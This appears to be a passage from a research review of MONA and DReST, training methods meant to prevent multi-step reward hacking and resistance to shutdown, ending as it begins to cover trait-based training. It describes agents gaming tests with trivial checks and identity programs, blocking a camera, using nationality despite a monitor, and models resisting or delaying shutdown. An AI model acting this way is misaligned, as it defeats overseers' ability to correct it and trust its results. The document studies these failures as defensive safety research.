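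Dropping the later rewards is the same as setting the discount factor γ to zero. But in a language-model loop, γ usually applies to tokens, and a step may be a whole response of several thousand tokens, so setting γ to zero would give credit only to the last token. Farquhar and colleagues therefore collect complete episodes as usual, cut each one into single-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward and run the ordinary policy-gradient update. The agent still encounters later steps during training, but they no longer affect the update for earlier ones.

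MONA therefore qualifies as a drop-in change. David Lindner, who worked on MONA, pointed out in a podcast interview (Filan, 2025) that it would change almost nothing in the usual chat setting, because an episode there is already one response. For an agent doing research, he suggested judging whether its approach is good after an hour of work, instead of scoring the result after a day.

MONA requires more work on feedback than on code, because someone has to supply an approval score for every step. Filan asked whether MONA might save computation, and Lindner replied that producing the approvals would probably take more resources than MONA saved.

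MONA and process supervision both score individual steps, so they are easy to confuse. But process supervision, as most developers now use it, still trains the model to maximise the sum of the step scores. A step can therefore earn credit for what it makes possible later, so the incentive for multi-step hacking remains.

### Why approval matters only to a short-sighted optimiser

Approval is a form of reward shaping. Potential-based shaping never changes which policy is optimal for a full-horizon optimiser, but it can change what a one-step optimiser does, and a small example shows why.

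An agent has to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. The agent can start by moving towards the box or by blocking the camera, and neither move earns a reward by itself. If it moves towards the box, its next step earns a reward of 1. If it blocks the camera, it can push in two boxes, and its next step earns 2. Rewards are not discounted.

The overseer assigns a potential of 0.8 to the starting position, 0.9 to a position near the box, 0.5 to a position with the camera blocked and 0 to the end of the episode. Approval for each move is the change in potential, so from the start, moving towards the box gets +0.1 and blocking the camera gets −0.3.

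| Training | Value of moving to the box | Value of blocking the camera | Best opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full horizon, no approval | 1 | 2 | Block |
| Full horizon, with approval | 0.2 | 1.2 | Block |
| One step, no approval | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| One step, with approval | 0.1 | −0.3 | Move to the box |

When the agent optimises over the full horizon, approval lowers the values of both moves by 0.8, the potential of the starting position, so their order doesn't change and the agent still blocks the camera. A one-step optimiser doesn't count the later terms that would cancel the approval, so approval determines its choice. Without approval, it has no reason to prefer either move.

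Whether MONA prevents the hack depends on how the overseer estimates the potentials. Suppose they were instead the highest scores the agent could get from each position, which are 1 near the box and 2 with the camera blocked. The one-step optimiser would then block the camera. More generally, Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward an optimal policy would collect, MONA's policy is also optimal for the original reward. They present this as proof that MONA can perform well, but it also means that when the original reward is faulty, approval based on perfect foresight about that reward brings the hack back.

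The MONA paper also proves that if approval equals the future reward an expert would collect, MONA does at least as well as that expert. MONA chooses the best next action assuming the expert will then take over, whereas imitation only copies the expert's action. This guarantee is also for the observed reward, so its value depends on how well that reward measures what the designers want.

### The theorem on control incentives

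Theorem 3.1 of the paper concerns control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, this incentive exists if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action through the variable to something the agent is optimising.

The action a_i directly affects the state s_i. According to the theorem, a MONA agent taking this action has a control incentive on s_i, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on all states and rewards from that point on.

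The proof follows the arrows. For an ordinary agent, a chain runs from the action through each later state to that state's reward:

a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j.

An ordinary RL agent optimises the later reward r_j, so it has an incentive to control everything between its action and that reward. A MONA agent's action still affects later states, but the objective for that action doesn't include later rewards. The action can affect its objective only through s_i, which affects the immediate reward or the approval.

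The agent therefore still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer by making an action look more useful than it is. The theorem also depends on the diagram being correct. If approval depends on what happens later in the episode, the action can affect approval through later states, and the agent again has an incentive to control those states.

The same reasoning applies to shutdown. Training gives an agent no reason to protect later rewards that it gets no credit for, unless the overseer approves of actions that keep it running. However, none of the experiments tested resistance to shutdown.

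### Tests that are too easy to fail

The first experiment used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash in a two-step coding task. The model read a problem in plain English and wrote ten tests for a solution. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The model then wrote a program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. The researchers kept a separate set of good tests out of training and used it to compute the gold reward.

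The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose careful tests get a perfect quality score and the program passes 70% of them, while trivial tests get a quality score of 0.8 and the program passes them all. The return is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 with careful tests and 0.08 + 1 = 1.08 with trivial ones, so ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the trivial tests. MONA updates the test-writing step using only the weighted test score, which is 0.1 for careful tests and 0.08 for trivial ones, so it reinforces the careful tests.

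Both methods used the same scores but produced different agents. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better programs, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. By about step 500 it was clearly hacking. When asked to sort a list, it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and repeated the same test ten times with an already sorted list, while the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary agent later settled on programs that returned a constant.

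Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents had higher observed reward, but the MONA agents did better on the held-out tests and kept improving throughout training. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both kinds of agent tried the hacking strategy during training, so a failure to discover it doesn't explain MONA's success.

Filan reasonably objected that the scorer was only supposed to check whether the tests were correct, and ten copies of a trivial test can all be correct. If trivial and careful tests got the same score, MONA's training would favour neither, and the outcome would depend on the model's initial tendencies. Lindner agreed that the scorer had probably favoured more thorough tests despite its instructions, and said the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considered this bias realistic, because a human overseer would find ten identical tests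 odd even if they couldn't explain what was wrong with them.

The comparison is still fair, since the ordinary agents had the same scorer and hacked anyway. But it shows that MONA works only if the action that sets up the hack looks at least slightly worse to the overseer than an honest one, though the overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack itself.

The set-up was also artificial because the researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer. It was already so good at simple programming that training would otherwise have hardly improved it. They think the instruction affected how it explored, in ways that are hard to identify.

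The second language-model task was deciding on loan applications. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that used applicants' nationality despite a monitor meant to prevent this, while MONA's agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.

### Hacking as a function of the horizon

The camera example above is a simplified version of Camera Dropbox, the paper's third environment. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes. It gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. An episode lasts at most 50 moves. The designers want the agent to push in one box and stop.

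To define approval, Farquhar and colleagues trained an expert that pushes in one box and never hacks, then calculated how much reward it would collect from each position. They computed the agent's best policy exactly by value iteration, a method that works backwards from the end of a plan, so undertraining cannot explain the results. They could also set the optimisation horizon, the number of steps the agent looks ahead, anywhere from 1 to 50.

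With a horizon of one step, the agent behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent began to hack, first from the starting positions where the hack took the fewest moves and eventually from all of them. In a variant where the agent needed several boxes to block the camera, hacking began only at longer horizons. The safe horizon therefore depends on how many steps the shortest hack takes, and a developer who doesn't know the hack wouldn't know that number.

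The researchers then added random noise to the approvals. An agent with noisy approvals had to look further ahead to do the task well, so the range of horizons that gave competent and honest behaviour narrowed. A usable range remained even with a lot of noise, which surprised Lindner. He cautioned that random noise is a mild kind of error. An overseer who consistently favoured actions that set up a hack would be more dangerous, and the experiment didn't include one.

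The short horizon prevents the hacking, and approval makes the agent useful. Without approval, the agent was less competent and needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval.

The team also ran Camera Dropbox with PPO and a neural network. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary PPO learned to block the camera, while MONA learned to push in one box. When the team started MONA from a policy that always hacked, MONA unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch.

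In this last test, MONA must have changed what training optimised, because a method that only slows training couldn't turn a hacking policy into an honest one. For the regularizers in earlier sections, it was often unclear whether they did more than slow training. The test also suggests that MONA has an advantage over penalties on distance from a reference policy, which help little if the reference policy already hacks. However, the test used perfect approvals, which a real overseer would not give.

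A longer horizon doesn't always mean a higher reward either. Lindner described two paths, one with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other with −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses the first path. An agent that looks two steps ahead chooses the second, because its first two rewards total 9 rather than −9, and one that looks three steps ahead chooses the first again, which totals 91. A short-sighted agent could similarly start on a hack by accident if the first move happened to look good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore could not prove, without strong assumptions about the environment, that MONA rules out any class of hacks.

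### Approval that depends on outcomes

Approving every step by hand takes a lot of work, so a developer might want to automate it. They could, for example, have a frozen model finish the episode after each of the agent's actions and use the final score as the approval. Because the frozen model isn't being trained, it can't learn to cooperate with the agent.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, and the hacking came back. The frozen model's decision depended on what the agent had given it in the first step, so the agent could learn which first steps led the model to the high-scoring decision based on nationality. Approval now measured the result instead of an overseer's view of whether the first step was sensible, so the faulty outcome reward again shaped that step.

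Approval in Camera Dropbox was also based on the score another policy would get, but it caused no hacking. That policy, an expert, pushes in one box whether or not the camera is blocked, so blocking the camera doesn't raise its score. Approval based on another policy's results is safe only if the agent can't get that policy to finish a hack.

The paper ranks six ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe.

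| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer judges whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | The agent can't use plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer judges how useful the action is if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| A research team or prediction market makes the forecast | It may foresee a high score without reporting that a hack produces it |
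| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Almost any hack that works in the simulator pays |
| The agent finishes the real task and its reward becomes the approval | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, and their main language-model experiments used it.

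Even careful human forecasts may not be safe. Filan argued that the danger is greatest when an overseer partly understands what an action will lead to. An overseer who doesn't foresee the hack has no reason to approve the action that sets it up, and one who fully understands the hack will reject it. But an overseer may correctly predict that an action will lead to a high score without seeing that the score will come from something bad. For example, the agent might set up a company or another program to pursue the goal, and the overseer can predict that this company or program will meet its target but not how.

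Lindner thought overseers would rarely be in this position, though he accepted that a prediction market could be. He said avoiding it was the key problem in designing approval and that the team had no general solution. Filan's example seems hard to dismiss, since a capable agent will often delegate work to other programs. An overseer who refused to approve any delegation would make the agent much less useful.

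The interview also covered an objection from Richard Ngo's 2020 post *Arguments against myopic training*. An overseer who judges actions by imagining their consequences may imagine an outcome that looks good but isn't. The policy with the highest approval could then be one that hacks over many steps. Lindner conceded that such a policy might be optimal under MONA, but he argued that training would be unlikely to find it because its small improvements wouldn't lead there. If he is right, part of MONA's protection comes from the path that training takes. A stronger optimiser could weaken that part, just as it could weaken a regulariser that leaves the optimum unchanged.

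### Replacing the perfect overseer with a trained one

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026), an independent reproduction, replaced the perfect approvals with learned ones. Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled episodes, one to predict how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour and the other to predict how likely it was to lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two predictions.

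| Training | PPO steps | Episodes with hacking | Episodes with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | about 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | about 1,000,000 | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 1,536 | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath calculated the first two rows from result files that the DeepMind team had released, rather than from new training runs. The rows therefore confirm what those files contain but don't test whether the PPO result can be repeated. Heath did rerun the value-iteration experiment.

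The last row is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe. The agent trained for less than 1/600 as long as the others and failed the task in most episodes. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that can hardly do anything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training might have made it competent or brought the hacking back. Most settings also had only one run.

Training the classifiers also required examples labelled as hacking. A developer who had those labels could often penalise the hack directly, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise a hack. A harder test would use an overseer that had learned only what useful progress looks like.

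### What MONA leaves unsolved or gives up

In the coding experiment, the model sometimes hacked the reward in a single step by writing a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer, instead of solving the problem. This hack needs no preparation in the first step, so MONA doesn't discourage it. The researchers suppressed it with a penalty on long programs, an ordinary fix that worked because they had noticed the hack.

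Developers also have to choose a step size. Lindner advised using the largest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. Larger steps give the agent more room both to find good strategies and to deceive its overseer. For a very capable system, even the largest safe step might be too short to be practical.

MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who predicted the value of each move would probably have given it a low score, so the researchers doubt that MONA could have produced it.

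Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example overstated the loss in performance. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so a top player's approval might have allowed it. Filan thought some of the new openings discovered by AI systems were better examples, because their value becomes clear only about ten moves later. He proposed training a Go program with approval given at a strong amateur's level and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea. The experiment would measure the alignment tax in a game where the true reward is known, which none of the paper's environments do for a task this difficult.

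Lindner is optimistic about how far systems trained with MONA could surpass their overseers, because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with it. He often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself. This argument may hold for proposals that an expert can assess by reading them, but it is weaker for work where even experts can't tell a good step from a bad one until they see the result.

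Removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't guarantee that the behaviour goes away. A model may have acquired goals earlier in training, or it may reason its way to a plan that commits its later actions to those goals. MONA doesn't reward such a plan, but it may not prevent it.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time because they judged that developers could still detect and patch reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They thought developers should improve monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised violations of some safety property and don't trust their monitor to catch them all, since full-horizon training against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to evade the monitor.

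The evidence for using MONA on realistic tasks was also thin. The team had started with more complex coding and multi-agent tasks, but in 2023 and 2024 they struggled to get multi-step reinforcement learning to work well on language models, with or without MONA. They also built an auction game in which two agents could earn more by taking turns to win cheaply. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tried to coordinate but went back to competitive bidding, as the MONA agents did, so there was no hacking for MONA to prevent. By June 2025, Lindner expected realistic experiments to be much easier, and he wanted to see them more than any other follow-up work. In the comments on the blog post, a member of the team wrote that its core researchers had moved on to other work and hoped that others would run these experiments.

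## DReST: a reward function meant to remove resistance to shutdown

Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) keeps the long horizon and directly targets resistance to shutdown, which the MONA experiments didn't test. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tried it on very simple agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to neural networks and language models.

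A trajectory is everything that happens in a run from start to shutdown, and its length is how long that takes. An agent that prefers long trajectories has a reason to delay shutdown, while one that prefers short trajectories has a reason to hasten it, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. Thornley and colleagues therefore want an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. If a run will last an hour, the agent should prefer doing its job well to doing it badly. But it should have no preference between a one-hour run and a two-hour run, however much more it could do in two hours. Such an agent has no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown.

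### Usefulness and neutrality

The researchers measure the two halves of this aim separately, with agents that collect coins in small gridworlds. Write P(ℓ) for the probability that a policy produces a run of length ℓ. Then

usefulness = Σ P(ℓ) × (average coins collected at length ℓ) / (most coins any policy could collect at length ℓ),

neutrality = −Σ P(ℓ) log₂ P(ℓ).

Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available for the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

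Suppose a button delays the end of the run. Without pressing it, the agent can reach a coin worth 2. If it presses the button, it has time to take either that coin or one worth 4.

| Policy | Usefulness | Neutrality | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press, take the 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Never press, take the 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Press half the time, take the best coin available | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Press half the time, always take the 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |

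Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the first row and DReST for the third. The definition of usefulness deliberately excludes the extra coins in the first row, because an agent that maximised average coins would always delay the end of the run.

### The reward formula

In DReST training, the agent goes through the same environment many times in a row. In episode i of this series, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

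λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

N is the number of earlier episodes in the series with the same length as the current one, and k is the number of possible lengths. If the agent had divided its earlier episodes evenly among the lengths, N would equal (i − 1)/k. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, so the reward shrinks when the agent has overused a length and grows when it has underused one. The divisor m is the most the agent could collect at the chosen length, so a perfect short episode is worth as much as a perfect long one before the λ adjustment.

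Suppose λ is 0.9, a series has four episodes with two possible lengths, and the agent always collects everything available, so c/m is 1. If it chooses the long run every time, then by the third episode N is 2, whereas an even split would make it 1. The exponent is the difference, 1, so the reward for that episode is 0.9.

| Choice of length | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Total |
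|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 3.70 |
| Long with probability 90% (average) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 3.81 |
| Long with probability 50% (average) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.01 |
| Long, short, long, short | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 4.11 |

Strict alternation earns the most, but the agent can alternate only if it knows what it did last time. If every episode looks the same to it, it can only choose the long run with a fixed probability p. The chance that the second episode repeats the length of the first is then p² + (1 − p)², and a repeat earns only λ times as much as a switch. A repeat is least likely when p is one half, so such an agent earns the most by flipping a coin. The advantage over always choosing the long run grows with the number of episodes. Over 32 episodes, always choosing the long run earns 15.9, and flipping a coin earns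 32.7 on average.

Once the agent has chosen a length, the factor λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) scales all its rewards equally, so it still does best by collecting as much reward as it can. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of more than one episode, every optimal policy has maximum usefulness and neutrality.

DReST therefore changes the optimal behavior only in the choice of run length. If the underlying reward is faulty, an agent trained with DReST has as much reason to exploit it within each run as an agent trained without DReST.

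### What fits an ordinary loop and what doesn't

DReST runs in standard training code. Cullen and colleagues used existing loops for PPO and A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic, an older relative of PPO). For language models, they started from a library version of RLOO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt. They rewrote the function that calculates the reward and changed two others so that the loop repeated each prompt 32 times. DReST is therefore a drop-in change, but only for methods that train a policy directly, because standard Q-learning and its relatives can't learn to choose at random.

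Unusually, DReST's reward for one episode depends on choices in earlier episodes. The code has to keep a running count of those choices, and the agent must have no access to it. Keeping the count from the agent is easy with a language model that answers one prompt at a time and remembers nothing between answers. An agent with lasting memory, shared files or a clock could tell the episodes apart and learn to alternate its choices, which would get it more reward. It would then be making a definite choice each time, which DReST is meant to prevent.

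The hidden count also affects PPO's value network, which predicts future reward, because the same situation earns different rewards at different points in the series. Thornley and colleagues expected the network's predictions to keep shifting, and thought this would help train the policy to be random.

Developers also have to balance λ against the length of the series. With λ = 0.9, an agent that has chosen the long run 31 times in a row gets a reward of about 0.2 for choosing it again and about 5.1 for its first short run, so training strongly reinforces a choice the agent rarely makes. But with λ = 0.5 and 64 episodes, an agent that chose its first short run in the last episode would get a reward of about three billion. Cullen and colleagues found that combining low values of λ with long series made training unstable and the agents less useful. With λ near 1 or a very short series, the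 incentive to vary run length was weak.

The divisor m is harder to determine outside a gridworld, since nobody knows the best possible result of an hour's programming. Thornley and colleagues tested the effect of leaving m out by varying the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. With λ = 0.9, neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10. A neutrality of 0.5 means the agent chooses its less frequent length about 11% of the time, which they consider random enough. They suggest that developers estimate m from the agent's actual scores, or lower λ if the estimates are poor.

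### From random choices to accepting shutdown

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that learns to choose randomly between short and long runs need not choose randomly between accepting and resisting shutdown, because the two choices have different forms. In the training environments, pressing the button settles how long the run lasts. In the real world, the agent can't be certain. Resisting might mean a 1% chance of an early shutdown and a 99% chance of a late one, and complying might reverse those odds. Either option could lead to either length, so the agent is choosing between sets of odds.

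They then argue that a competent agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to change the odds between them. In their example, an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose which flavour a customer gets for free, and the server will bias the wheel for a dollar. A customer with no preference among the flavours won't pay the dollar.

In one test prompt that Cullen and colleagues wrote for language models, for example, the model has to draft a speech for a mayor. It can spend some of its time making a late shutdown more likely, but doing so lowers the quality of the speech.

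| Option | Shutdown after 60,000 steps | Shutdown after 110,000 steps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Make late shutdown more likely | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score interferes with shutdown, but the intended agent compares the options separately for each length. Interfering scores one point lower in both columns, so the intended agent leaves shutdown alone.

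The argument applies only when resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent. If delaying shutdown had no downside, the agent would have no reason to refrain and might do it at random. Thornley and colleagues consider it plausible that resisting always has a downside, since the agent could have put the effort into its task.

These preferences are also what economists call incomplete, and no single score for each trajectory can describe them. Suppose an agent chooses at random between a short run worth 1 coin and a long run worth 1, and also between that short run and a long run worth 2, but always takes the long run worth 2 over the long run worth 1. The short run would need the same score as each long run, but the long runs would need different scores. Several theorems imply that agents will often have an incentive to prevent or cause shutdown, but these theorems assume complete preferences,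 so they don't apply to this agent. DReST thus uses ordinary reward maximisation to train a policy that doesn't maximise any score over trajectories.

### Experiments with gridworld agents

In the 2024 experiments, each agent learned a table of action probabilities for a single gridworld. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten "default agents" with an ordinary reward for coins. In the main gridworld, the DReST agents reached an average neutrality of 0.99 and usefulness of 0.90, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for the default agents. DReST requires whole series of episodes, but both groups learned to collect coins at about the same speed because a DReST agent learns about both coins and lengths from every episode.

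A table can't show whether neutrality carries over to new situations, so Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on others, with five runs per method.

| Agent | Usefulness in training | Usefulness in new gridworlds | Neutrality in new gridworlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
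| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents kept most of their neutrality in new gridworlds. They were also more useful there than the default agents. The researchers put the difference at 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C, though the rounded averages give 17% for A2C. The result surprised them, and they suggest that acting randomly kept the agents from memorising the training gridworlds.

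The DReST agents' higher usefulness may have other explanations. They chose shorter runs much more often, and a short run may be easier to complete perfectly. The researchers also tried 48 combinations of settings for PPO with DReST and only 18 for PPO with the default reward. Usefulness depends on the chosen length, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the DReST agents collected more coins.

Training on a more varied set of gridworlds made DReST agents much more neutral in new ones. Most of the 976 training gridworlds were rotated, reflected or shifted copies of 34 originals. DReST agents trained with PPO on the 34 originals alone had a neutrality of 0.524 in new gridworlds after 20 million steps, compared with 0.805 for agents trained on the full set.

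### Experiments with language models

In the first version of the language-model experiments, from April 2026, researchers fine-tuned the small model Llama-3.2-3B on descriptions of gridworlds, then gave the fine-tuned models the option of influencing a human overseer to delay shutdown. Models trained with the default reward did so 91% of the time, and models trained with DReST did so 47% of the time. The 47% figure is hard to interpret because a model that had only learned to answer two-option questions at random would also choose to influence the overseer about half the time.

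The June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test, in which Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts about ordinary work. In one prompt, the model has to write a policy memo. It can keep the default shutdown time and produce a memo that scores 7 or 6, or request extra time and produce one that scores 10 or 8. DReST rewards the model for choosing randomly between the 7 and the 10 and avoiding the 6 and the 8.

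On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, both models did almost exactly that. Qwen chose the longer run 99.5% of the time before training and 48.7% afterwards. Llama's rate fell from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both models almost never picked the worse result for a given length.

The researchers then used 500 prompts like the one about the mayor's speech, in which delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length. None of the training prompts involved odds of this kind.

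| Model | Mean probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen after DReST | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama before training | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama after DReST | 0.23 | 0% |

This is evidence for the theory, because random answering would have moved both models towards 0.5. Instead, Qwen went past 0.5 and Llama moved farther away from it.

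In theory, however, a fully neutral agent would never give up anything to influence shutdown, and these models still assigned substantial probability to doing so. The last column is reassuring only if the model always gives its most likely answer. A model that samples its answers and has a 23% chance of interfering each time would interfere at least once in ten independent opportunities about 92% of the time.

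The comparison also lacks a control that the April version had. It uses the released models as baselines, so it doesn't show how much of the change would have come from training on the same prompts with an ordinary reward. The models only picked lettered options in a described scenario and didn't act in an environment where they could delay a real shutdown.

Three further sets of 200 prompts checked whether the models had learned the intended rule. Qwen mostly had: it tended to influence shutdown when that raised the score at every length, was close to indifferent when the scores were unaffected, and tended not to when it lowered them. Llama tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so would have raised the score at every length. It seems to have learned a rule closer to "leave shutdown alone", which may be safe but isn't a lack of preference, and would make the model less useful.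 Qwen's near-indifference when the scores were unaffected also confirms that the protection depends on resistance lowering the score.

### What neutrality costs

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutral agents perform badly whenever a longer run would let them do more. He compares their reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: you will either go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The flaw is that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best at each run length but ignores its power to change the length. In Thorstad's example, pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five, enough to collect every coin, but the neutral agent presses it only half the time.

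He adds that the loss can be arbitrarily large, since the example can include any number of coins within reach of the longer run. As a share of the best possible result, the loss depends on the number of run lengths. With two equally likely lengths, the agent gets at least half of the best result on average, but with ten it might get only a tenth.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday meaning. They say an agent that satisfies the theory would choose the length of its run at random only in environments where it can fix that length with certainty. In other environments, such an agent would treat its odds of shutdown as given and do the best work it could under those odds. Thornley argued in a 2025 paper that this is enough to make an agent useful, but the team has not yet tested the claim.

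The reply works best when people decide how long the agent runs, because little is lost if the agent accepts their decision. Thorstad's objection still applies to an agent that should judge for itself how long a job needs. A fully neutral agent that needed another hour to finish a proof wouldn't spend any effort to get that hour.

Thorstad also doubts that DReST's benefits justify its drawbacks. Agents that care about human wishes would treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that carrying on is dangerous, so he thinks the case for DReST depends on agents that are badly misaligned. He thinks the evidence for such agents is thin. Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models, and three of the most capable models of 2025 kept working despite a shutdown warning 88% to 95% of the time. A plain instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in the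 third, Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

Thornley and colleagues intend DReST as a second line of defence for agents that have learned the wrong goals, so evidence about agents that obey clear instructions doesn't show that DReST is unnecessary. Thorstad is right that its value depends on how likely agents are to learn the wrong goals.

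### Whether trained randomness is a lack of preference

DReST rewards an agent for varying unpredictably how long it runs before shutdown, so its random choices may reflect a learned habit of mixing rather than a lack of preference about length. Similarly, a poker player who bluffs at random because predictable players lose money can still care how a hand ends.

The researchers avoid part of the problem by defining preferences in terms of behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. They point out that behavioural definitions are common in economics and decision theory, and that shutdown is a problem of behaviour. Similarly, if a person picks one option 60% of the time and the other 40%, we usually conclude that they have no firm preference.

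But a definition can't guarantee that an agent that chooses randomly between short and long runs in one setting won't spend resources to change the odds in another. Thornley and colleagues rely on the agent's competence for this. An agent would be wasting resources if it could have chosen the long run without giving anything up, chose randomly instead, and then spent resources to change the odds. They expect the rest of an advanced agent's training to eliminate such waste.

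This might fail because, like the poker player, an agent could habitually mix its choices and still be willing to give something up for a particular result when an unfamiliar situation offers one. The Qwen results suggest that mixing and refusing to make such trades go together to some extent, but the Llama results show that training can also produce a different rule. Thornley and colleagues call their argument somewhat speculative and plan to test whether language-model agents satisfy its assumptions.

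### Whether neutrality survives further training

Training for capability might teach an agent not to waste effort, but it might also teach it to maximise its expected score. These lessons conflict in the example of the mayor's speech, where interfering with shutdown raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5. If developers later trained the agent with an ordinary reward in environments like that one, the reward would favour interfering. Such training reduced the default agents' neutrality to zero in the gridworlds.

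A developer could avoid this by using DReST in every environment where the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. Thornley and colleagues note that the DReST factor can multiply any reward. Cullen and colleagues propose that companies modify the environments they already planned to use so that the agent can affect episode length, such as by stopping early or requesting more time. But they propose this for deterministic environments, and the conflict arises in environments where outcomes depend on chance. The developer would also have to find every way in which an agent could influence its shutdown. No experiment has yet trained a neutral agent further with an ordinary reward and measured how much of its neutrality remains.

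DReST appears to require only modestly more training so far. In the gridworlds, DReST agents became more useful than the default agents on new tasks within the first 10 million of 100 million training steps. In the April language-model experiment, DReST models became fairly useful almost as quickly as the default models but took much longer to reach maximum usefulness. Repeating a prompt 32 times takes little compute when the answer is one letter but would take far more for tasks that last hours, although loops such as GRPO already sample several responses to each prompt.

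Neutrality, like the agent's other goals, could fail to carry over to new situations. If so, it would be a poor fallback, because it would fail in the same cases as the training it is meant to back up. Thornley and colleagues think neutrality should be easier to instil than good goals, because the rule is simple and the length of a run is easy to observe, which lets developers reward neutrality accurately. Cullen and colleagues plan to compare how well neutrality and other trained rules generalise.

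## Training beneficial traits with ordinary reinforcement learning

DReST needs a new reward formula and a loop that repeats each prompt. A developer can instead leave the algorithm unchanged and change only some of the prompts and how their answers are graded. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., OpenAI, 2026) tested this by replacing 5% of the data in a realistic training run with conversations that rewarded good character. The model then behaved better on many tests that had little obvious connection with those conversations. If results like this hold up, good data might make a new training objective unnecessary.

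### The traits and the grading

The researchers drew up fifteen traits. Some concern honesty, such as truthfulness and "metacognitive transparency", which means showing assumptions and doubts clearly enough for a person to inspect them. Another, corrigibility, includes accepting correction or shutdown. Others include planning for what could go wrong and applying standards that would still seem fair if the parties swapped places.

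The researchers combined these traits with twelve domains, including health, law, creative writing and mathematics. A language model received a description of one trait and one domain and wrote a realistic conversation that tested the trait. The researchers steered the model towards hard cases where neither ordinary helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be good enough.

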